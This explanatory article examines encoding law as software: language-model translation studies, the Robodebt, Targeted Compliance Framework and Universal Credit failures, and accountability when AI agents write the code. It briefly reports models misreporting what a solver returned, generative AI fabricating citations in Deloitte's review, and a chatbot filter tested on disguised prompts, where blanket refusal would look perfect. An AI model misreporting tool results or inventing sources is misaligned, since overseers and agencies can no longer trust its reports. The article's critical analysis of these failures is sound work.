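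Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5 summarise the decisions, which they acknowledge may have removed distracting details and borderline facts. Their verification loop improved the results up to about ten rounds, but by 14 rounds the F1 on the Korean cases had fallen by 16.3 points. They concede that the loop checks whether the code is a well-formed procedure but can't guarantee that the code preserves the statute's meaning.

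#### Rules for a chatbot

*Executable Governance for AI* (December 2025) describes a system that produces rules for testing or restricting AI systems. The researchers ran it on parts of the EU AI Act, a US risk management framework for AI, the US health privacy rule (HIPAA) and Microsoft's internal AI standard. Language models extract each rule, criticise it and repair it, producing a record with separate fields for the actor, conditions, exceptions and requirement. Most of these fields contain ordinary sentences, so another program or model still has to interpret them.

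The researchers compared the records with rules that human annotators had extracted. Among passages where the annotators had found a rule, the system found at least one in 55% of those from the AI Act and in 71% to 76% of those from the other documents. The average similarity of the fields was only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rules "closely match strong human baselines".

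In a separate test, the researchers used three HIPAA rules to filter a chatbot's answers. One of them forbids using genetic information to set insurance terms. On 60 prompts, many of them disguised or built up in steps, the violation rate fell from 34% to 5%.

Here another language model judged each answer against a description of the extracted rule, so it wouldn't have detected a qualifier that the extraction had dropped from HIPAA. The researchers didn't report how many lawful answers the filter blocked, and a chatbot that refused every request would have scored 0%. The figures also need explaining, because 20 prompts of each kind can't produce rates such as 58% or 2% unless the researchers averaged several runs.

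#### US privacy laws in Python

In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, Singhal and Breaux (2025) had GPT-4o translate state data breach notification laws into Python. They collected 332 paragraphs from 13 states and kept 182 for the final test. For each paragraph, the model received a set of Python classes for elements such as rules, definitions and exceptions, plus three similar paragraphs with finished code.

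The generated code ran 99.2% of the time and passed 89.4% of the tests. But each paragraph has many tests, and the code for only 40% of paragraphs passed all of them on the first attempt. For 62.1% of paragraphs, at least one of three attempts passed every test, but identifying which one required the answer key.

The answer key was a set of translations that the first author wrote by hand in two weeks, so the scores measure agreement with one annotator. The model was good at finding defined terms. It did badly on exemptions, with precision and recall of 37.5%, and on the links between rules, where precision was 33.1%. Those links matter because they show which rule overrides another.

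The code runs, but it doesn't decide anything. Maryland lets a company delay the notice if the police say it would obstruct an investigation, or while the company works out who was affected. Simplified, the encoding looks like this:

```python
rule.type = PERMISSION
rule.description = "may be delayed"
rule.conditions = ["police say notice would obstruct their work",
                   "company is finding out who was affected"]
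```

Python stores the two conditions as text and can't test whether either is true. The published example also doesn't show that meeting one of them is enough. Singhal and Breaux present their format as a structured abstraction of the law, which could help people trace requirements or draw diagrams. A system that blocked or released notices would need another layer of code.

#### Traffic rules for self-driving cars

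In *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026) worked on rules that a self-driving car could follow as it drives. They asked Llama 3.3 to translate the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run as Prolog. A syntax checker returns any errors to the model. Later stages of the design test each rule on small scenarios, run it in a traffic simulation and submit it to legal and transport experts.

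Three reviewers with experience of logic programming assessed four translated rules. By majority vote, they found three faithful to the source text, but only one was correct Logical English after the syntax check. The model identified one of the two errors the checker reported and fixed neither. The study did not include expert legal review, so success here means agreement with human readers of the Highway Code. With so few rules and one older model, the study provides little evidence about what current agents can do.

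A worked example in the study, separate from the review, contains an error that would matter on the road. Drivers must stop at the line unless the light is green. On amber they may go on only if they have already crossed the line or are so close to it that stopping might cause a collision. Simplified, the model's encoding was:

```
must stop   if the light is not green
may go on   if the light is amber and
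               (the car has crossed the line or is too close to stop)
```

When the light turns amber just in front of the car, both rules apply and neither has priority. A driving adviser could show a person the conflict, but a car acting on the encoding needs one answer immediately, and stopping could cause the collision that the exception is meant to prevent.

### From messy facts to the inputs of the rule

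Even with the priority fixed, the car needs to know whether it is "too close to stop". Its sensors measure distance and speed, and perhaps how wet the road is. Somebody has to write or train a program that turns those measurements into yes or no. Every system that enforces a rule needs this translation as well as the one from law to code:

```
result = rule(classify(evidence))
```

If `classify` is wrong, a faithful `rule` still gives the wrong result. Suppose the tenant's lease mentions a charge for "building services", which covers the lift and the cleaning, but a model concludes from it that her rent includes heating. The code then applies the exception to her household, which it doesn't cover, and she loses €300. Tests of `rule` wouldn't reveal the error, because they supply facts that are already classified.

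Small error rates compound when a rule needs many facts. If a program classifies each fact correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every fact right for 86% of households under a rule that needs three facts, but for only 36% under a rule that needs 20. Any wrong fact can change the result, though not all of them do.

Before answering a checklist question, the system in *Code-as-Auditor* splits it into four questions about who acted in the case, what they did, when, and where. When Kim and colleagues removed this step, recall on the Korean cases fell by 37.9 points.

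In one case, an agency passed facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 and published the details in October 2021. A model that directly judged the case concluded that the agency had complied, because it had disclosed the arrangement. The question about timing showed that nobody could have looked up the arrangement for the first 16 months.

The system can also mark evidence as missing, in which case it doesn't count the condition as a violation. That suits a regulator who has to prove a breach. But Kim's group acknowledge that the system can't tell whether a record contains no answer or the model overlooked it. The rule also fits badly when a company audits itself under the GDPR, which requires companies to be able to demonstrate compliance. In that case, a missing record may be the problem the audit should find.

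When AI agents use company data, some facts become harder to establish, including what the data is being used for. Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company that collects addresses for deliveries can't simply reuse them for something else. An encoding of that rule can be short, but a database query for addresses looks the same whether the agent is planning a delivery route or an advertising campaign. A check that relies on the agent's stated purpose is only as reliable as that statement.

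In *Machine-readable governance* (September 2026), the ODI, a British non-profit that works on data, announces a project on whether companies can enforce such rules when an agent queries or acts on data. The project has no results yet.

### Why a company may encode its duties leniently

A company that practises compliance by design encodes limits on itself, unlike a benefits agency, which encodes rules about other people's money. Hildebrandt expects the power to interpret the law to shift to the people who design these systems. In compliance by design, those people work for, or sell to, the company that must comply.

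Another Korean case shows what a lenient reading could look like. The police reported a data breach, but the organisation told the people affected only after it had received the results of an investigation, four months later. The law required notice "without delay". A programmer could start the clock at either event:

```python
clock_starts = investigation_results   # lenient
clock_starts = police_report           # strict
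```

Under the lenient line, the organisation's dashboard would show that it had notified people promptly, even though the duty had applied since the police report. When GPT-5 judged the case directly, it misread the legal basis, so a model could give a company a lenient encoding without being asked for one.

Such readings can accumulate without anyone acting in bad faith. If a blocking rule is too strict, sales staff notice the lost orders the same day and ask the programmers to relax it. If it is too lenient, sales continue as usual, and the people it fails to protect may never find out. The programmers therefore hear mostly about rules that are too strict. Large fines can have the opposite effect, making a company block doubtful cases to be safe, whoever turns out to be liable for the mistake.

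None of these studies measured whether companies' encodings favour the companies that wrote them. To test this, researchers could have a company and a consumer group encode the same duty separately, then use a solver to list the cases where the two encodings differ. Independent lawyers would decide those cases. If the company's errors mostly reduced its own obligations, a regulator would have good reason to ask for the code as well as the compliance report.

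## Who answers for the interpretation the code applies

A regulator that finds a lenient line in a company's compliance code still has to decide whom to hold responsible. It could be the programmer who wrote the line, the manager who approved it, the firm that sold the software or the company that ran it. People who lose a benefit because of faulty code have a similar problem, and "responsible" can mean at least four things. Take the tenant who pays for her own heating but loses her €300 because the code excludes all tenants:

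| Responsibility | What it means for the tenant | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to interpret | Settling whether the exception covers her | The courts, and the agency until a court rules |
| Duty to check | Comparing the code with the provision before and after release | The agency, which may pay others to help |
| Liability for harm | Giving her the €300 and making good any further loss | The agency, which may then claim against a vendor under its contract |
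| Duty to explain and correct | Telling her the reason, then repairing the code and past decisions | The agency, or the legislature if the provision itself is at fault |

The encoder chose the reading that cost the tenant her money, but the right-hand column doesn't list the encoder or the company that developed the language model, if the agency used one.

Three public systems, two in Australia and one in the UK, show how these responsibilities work in practice. People designed the rules and wrote the code for all three, so none of the failures below came from an AI encoder.

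### Robodebt

The Australian government began robodebt in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The system compared the incomes people had reported with tax office data. It relied on a method called income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year:

```python
assumed_income = annual_income / 26    # 26 fortnights in a year
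```

Suppose a worker earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and receives benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings for the months on benefits. The formula spreads her earlier earnings evenly across the tax year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program calculates that she was overpaid and raises a debt.

Her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, which an annual average can't show. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the government's method of averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia reprints, the commission also criticised internal legal advice that seemed to treat an averaged debt as proof that the person had failed to report a change in income. Such a failure would have justified a penalty on top of the debt.

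The code did what its designers wanted, so testing it against their plan would have found nothing wrong. In November 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ, a legal magazine, the commission found no evidence that anyone gave this advice at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme.

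Tribunals later rejected averaging in many individual appeals, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. The government still kept using averaging until 2019. A tribunal's decision settled the appeal in front of it but did not make the department change the program for everyone else.

The scheme ended after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the court made orders, agreed by both sides, affirming that averaged tax data alone was not enough to establish a debt. The judge noted that the decision-maker had no material that could support the conclusion that Amato owed money.

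Australia's government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts a total of more than 500,000 victims. The government settled with victims in 2020, so public money paid for the harm.

Establishing individual responsibility took much longer. The commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes dishonesty and collusion to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. In March 2026, more than six years after the court's orders, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published its report on six people referred to it over the scheme.

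### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers can lose income support if they repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sets the policy, and a separate agency, Services Australia, makes the payments. Until 2022, the law said that the department's Secretary "must" reduce or cancel a payment after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Simplified, the final stage of the system worked like this:

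```python
if persistent_failures and not reasonable_excuse:
    cancel_payment()
```

In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may", so an official also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response. It might not be, for example, if somebody missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. The agencies didn't change the code, so the computer still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse.

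The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people before the Secretary paused them in July 2024. Those people had to wait four weeks and apply again for a payment that was below the poverty line.

The department had prepared the amendment itself. Its policy team thought the legal team knew how the automated process worked, while the legal team thought the policy team understood what the new wording would do. The lawyers later said the amendments "were never designed to support automation of decisions". In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting on this and other questions was "critically important". The department replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, and the Ombudsman saw no further objection from Services Australia.

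Both agencies had quality checks, but none compared the program with the amended law. The department tested new versions of the software against its business rules. Services Australia looked for decisions that lacked legal support, but assumed the automatic cancellations had it.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department received draft advice in March 2024 and continued the cancellations until July. The Ombudsman thought the department should have stopped well before then, and concluded that it had apparently passed the risk to job seekers.

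Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act treats a decision made by computer as the Secretary's own. This formally gives job seekers someone to hold to account, but it doesn't ensure that the Secretary knows what the computer is deciding. Parliament had also ordered the Secretary to issue a framework of digital protections, covering matters such as transparency and natural justice, but more than three years later the Secretary hadn't done so.

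The Ombudsman could only recommend changes, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted. In December 2025 the government announced money for compensation and better safeguards on discretion, according to the department's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). In August 2026 the department was still publishing updates on its work to return the framework to "lawful administration".

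#### Comparing the code with the law

The department also hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review whether the system matched the law and policy. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports almost no traceability between the legislation and the code. To find out how the system had decided a case, staff had to reverse engineer it. Deloitte tested 368 business rules:

| Result | Rules | Share |
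|---|---|---|
| Fully met | 83 | 23% |
| Partially met | 192 | 52% |
| Not met | 62 | 17% |
| No evidence either way | 31 | 8% |

A rule counted as "not met" if it had no basis in law or policy, or if the reviewers couldn't find it in the code, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of the rules were unlawful. Deloitte describes the matching as subjective because the documentation was so poor.

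Separately from the cancellations, the department had found several "defects" that affected 1,326 people. Deloitte considered that word imprecise because most of the problem lay in how the designers had translated the programme's rules into system logic. In two cases the software had worked as designed since 2018 and still given wrong results. Deloitte says these errors went undetected for more than five years, but the Ombudsman reports that the department's IT staff had identified one in April 2020. If so, either the IT staff failed to alert the people who could act on it, or those people did not respond.

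Deloitte also calculated that the system handled over 99.9% of cases without an identified error. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because most errors of interpretation would go unidentified when nobody can easily trace a decision to the law.

After the review was published, a welfare academic found that it cited works that don't exist. According to Fortune (2025), the corrected version removed fabricated quotes attributed to a federal judge. Deloitte also rewrote its summary of the Amato case.

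Letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* show that Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that it confirmed the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to Deloitte using AI to analyse the system's code, but complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors. It asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.

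Deloitte stood by its findings, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026. False citations don't show that the count of business rules is wrong. But Deloitte also used AI in its technical work on the code, so it would be sensible for someone else to recheck a sample of the 368 rules.

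### Universal Credit and the early payday

Universal Credit is a British benefit for people on low incomes, in or out of work. The government calculates it for monthly "assessment periods" that start on the date of a person's claim. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next.

Her employer paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. If the month ended on a weekend, the money came a day or two early, and two months' wages fell into the same period. Parents could earn a certain amount, called the work allowance, before their benefit fell. The computer then deducted 63% of anything above it:

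```python
deduction = max(0, 0.63 * (wages_in_period - 192))    # allowance in 2018
```

The same wages therefore led to different deductions:

| | One wage in each period | Two wages, then none |
|---|---|---|
| First period | £176.40 | £473.76 |
| Second period | £176.40 | £0 |
| Total deducted | £352.80 | £473.76 |

Each early payday cost Johnson about £121, because she could use only one allowance for two months' wages. Someone with her dates lost the allowance four times in 2018, a total of about £484, which is close to her own estimate of £500 a year. Her benefit also varied from about £480 to over £900 a month. Another claimant, Claire Woods, turned down a promotion because of how the system would have treated her higher pay.

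Four women challenged the government over Regulation 54, which says that earned income "in respect of" a period is "to be based on the actual amounts received in that period". The Divisional Court thought this wording allowed adjustments when a wage clearly belonged to another month. In the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), Lady Justice Rose held, "with some reluctance", that it did not. Many claimants receive commissions or lump sums for work done over several months, and the wording did not specify when to adjust such payments.

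Rose also considered that the drafters had wanted a computer to make the calculation without an official's judgment. Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* examines the case under the heading "the demands of automation". The plan to automate the benefit became a reason to read the regulation in a way that suited a computer.

The women still won because all three judges held that it was irrational for the government to refuse an exception for this problem, which was predictable and affected possibly 85,000 claimants. The government argued that an exception would mean rebuilding the calculator, which one official estimated would cost at least £7.35 million and another estimated would cost hundreds of millions. Rose did not accept that programmers couldn't make the computer recognise two roughly equal wages around a known payday. She also found nothing in the planning documents showing that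 anyone had told the minister about the problem.

The code had therefore applied regulation 54 correctly, and would have passed even a perfect test against the regulation's text. The fault lay in the regulations, which lacked an exception that the government could not lawfully refuse to make. Only the government could correct that. In October 2020 the minister introduced legislation allowing the department to move a wage into another period, according to an answer published by Parallel Parliament.

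When an MP asked about compensation for past losses, the answer in StreetGuide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2020) described a remedy for future cases. At least one claimant successfully appealed past decisions. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (Upper Tribunal, 2023), a judge set aside four decisions from 2020, two of which predated the Court of Appeal's judgment, and told the government to remake them lawfully. Each had put the claimant's entitlement at £0.

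### Should the code have legal status?

In all three cases, people had to challenge a program that had no legal authority of its own. One proposal, in line with the OECD's definition of rules as code, is to give code official status. The Digital Government Hub suggests making the regulation, its plain-language logic and its code all official.

The best argument for making an agency publish the code as its official version is that the government would then be responsible for the interpretation. At present a vendor may choose the meaning of "income" without the agency noticing. Publication would let applicants, charities and rival vendors see the choice and object to it. Members of Parliament who had to approve new code along with the change from "must" to "may" would probably have asked where the program let an official decide.

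But code with official status can still differ from the text. If the code prevails, a typing error can change the law, and few legislators could have spotted it. If the text prevails, people who relied on the code may find they followed the wrong rule.

The 2021 report *Legislation as Code for New Zealand*, by Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes, instead treats code as one interpretation of the law, which may be wrong and which people must remain free to challenge. This view fits the courts' role better. In the Johnson case, the Court of Appeal agreed with the lower court that officials can't distort the language of a regulation to rescue a computer design based on a legal mistake, whatever the cost.

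This position only works if somebody brings a challenge. Most people with a wrong robodebt notice had neither the money nor the knowledge to fight it, and individual tribunal wins didn't stop the scheme. A right to challenge the code therefore needs to come with a duty on the agency to apply a successful challenge to everyone in the same situation.

Financial firms have developed a third approach for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Firms must report these trades to regulators. Through their trade association, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, they agree on a common reading of the reporting rules and maintain it as shared code.

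When firms agree on a shared interpretation, they don't each have to interpret the same rule, and regulators get more consistent data. A regulator that disagrees with the interpretation can also raise it once with the whole industry. But agreement among firms doesn't bind a court, and their shared interest in light obligations may lead to the kind of lenient encoding that a single company might write for itself. The approach is better suited to report formats than to rules that protect customers, who have no say in the interpretation.

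The first two proposals can be combined. An agency could publish code as its official interpretation and promise to follow it, while leaving courts free to overrule it. If a court did so, the agency could protect people who had relied on the published code in good faith. The tenant would know which interpretation the agency had applied to her and whom to challenge.

### Law and guidance on automated decisions

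Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes an American precursor to these cases, in which programmers working on Colorado's benefits system encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. Citron argued that such programmers in effect make new policy without the public notice and comment that US law normally requires for new rules. Among other measures, she proposed audit trails that record which rules a program applied, and a requirement that hearing officers explain how much they relied on the computer.

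Rónán Kennedy has written about the related problem of keeping judicial review effective when software does the administration. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted within its powers and considered what it had to consider, which is hard if the body can't explain how it reached the decision. Deloitte warned that the Australian department would struggle to show who, if anyone, had made a contested decision, and whether that person had authority to make it. Of 41 key decisions in the framework, a computer made 30 entirely and strongly influenced another seven.

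The Australian Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions offers more practical advice:

- Agencies should make sure that a system doesn't prevent officials from using a discretion the law gives them.
- They should get independent legal advice before automating a discretion, because the courts haven't clearly settled whether a person must always exercise it.
- They should test a system from the legislation itself, repeat the tests after every modification, and keep monitoring its decisions for as long as it runs.

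Following the last of these would probably have exposed the cancellation error in 2022, if the agency had treated a change in the law like a change in the software. But the guide can't make an agency do so, and the Ombudsman's findings show how easily two agencies' checks can both miss the same mistake.

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The word "solely" matters because a rule that depends only on whether a human was involved can miss failures like the Australian one, where an official decided whether each job seeker had a reasonable excuse but never considered the question that Parliament had added.

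### When an AI agent writes the code

AI is suited to some of the work of encoding, but other parts are harder to delegate. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), Mauro Zamboni argues that AI can help legislatures gather, organise and compare knowledge, but that institutions with democratic authority should decide the law's direction and take responsibility for it.

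Zamboni writes about legislation, but the distinction also helps with encoding. An AI agent could list the possible meanings of "income" and count how many households each would exclude. Choosing one is a legal judgment, even if it takes only one word of code. An agency can make that choice provisionally because the legislature gave it the job of applying the law. An AI agent has no such authority, so somebody at the agency has to adopt its reading.

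An agent may settle a question of interpretation without telling anyone that the question existed. When people write the code, an investigator can usually find out later what they were thinking. The robodebt commission heard 115 witnesses, and the Ombudsman could read the emails about "must" and "may". If a model used income before tax because that was the more common pattern in its training data, there may be no meeting or email that explains why.

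Soni and Kennedy call this a black box problem and suggest prompting models to reason step by step, which partly shows how a model reached its answer. But the reasoning shown may be misleading. In the contract experiments by Wang and colleagues, models presented answers as a solver's result when the solver had returned something else. An agency therefore needs its own record of each interpretive choice and can't rely on the model's explanation.

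Human approval can also become a formality. A lawyer who signs off on 7,000 lines of AI-written code takes responsibility for every interpretation in it, but may have thought about only a few of them. The policy and legal teams in the Australian department each relied on the other to understand the system, and an agent's polished draft could give both teams another reason not to ask how it works. The false citations in Deloitte's report got past both the firm's own review and the department that accepted the report.

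It would help if reviewers approved specific choices instead of whole programs. The lawyer might sign a statement that back pay counts in the year it is paid, and give a reason. If nobody at the agency can give a reason, nobody there has really made the decision. Approving choices separately takes more time than signing once for the whole program, so agencies would need to reserve it for choices that change somebody's result.

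A model can also spread one reading across many agencies. US states run their own benefits systems, and differences between them sometimes reveal that somebody has misread a federal rule. If most states used the same model, those differences could disappear. A court that corrected one state's program wouldn't automatically correct the others. Vendors that supply encodings to several agencies could keep a list of who uses each one and notify them all when a court or an agency finds an error.

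The model's developer would struggle to check each encoding, since it may not know which statute its customer is working on. In the Deloitte affair, the department asked Deloitte for its money back, not the maker of the AI tool, which makes sense because Deloitte had chosen the tool and promised the report. But only the developer can retrain the model or see that customers in many places are reporting the same kind of misreading. It could reasonably have a duty to investigate such reports and warn other customers, while the agency remains answerable to the person who lost the benefit.
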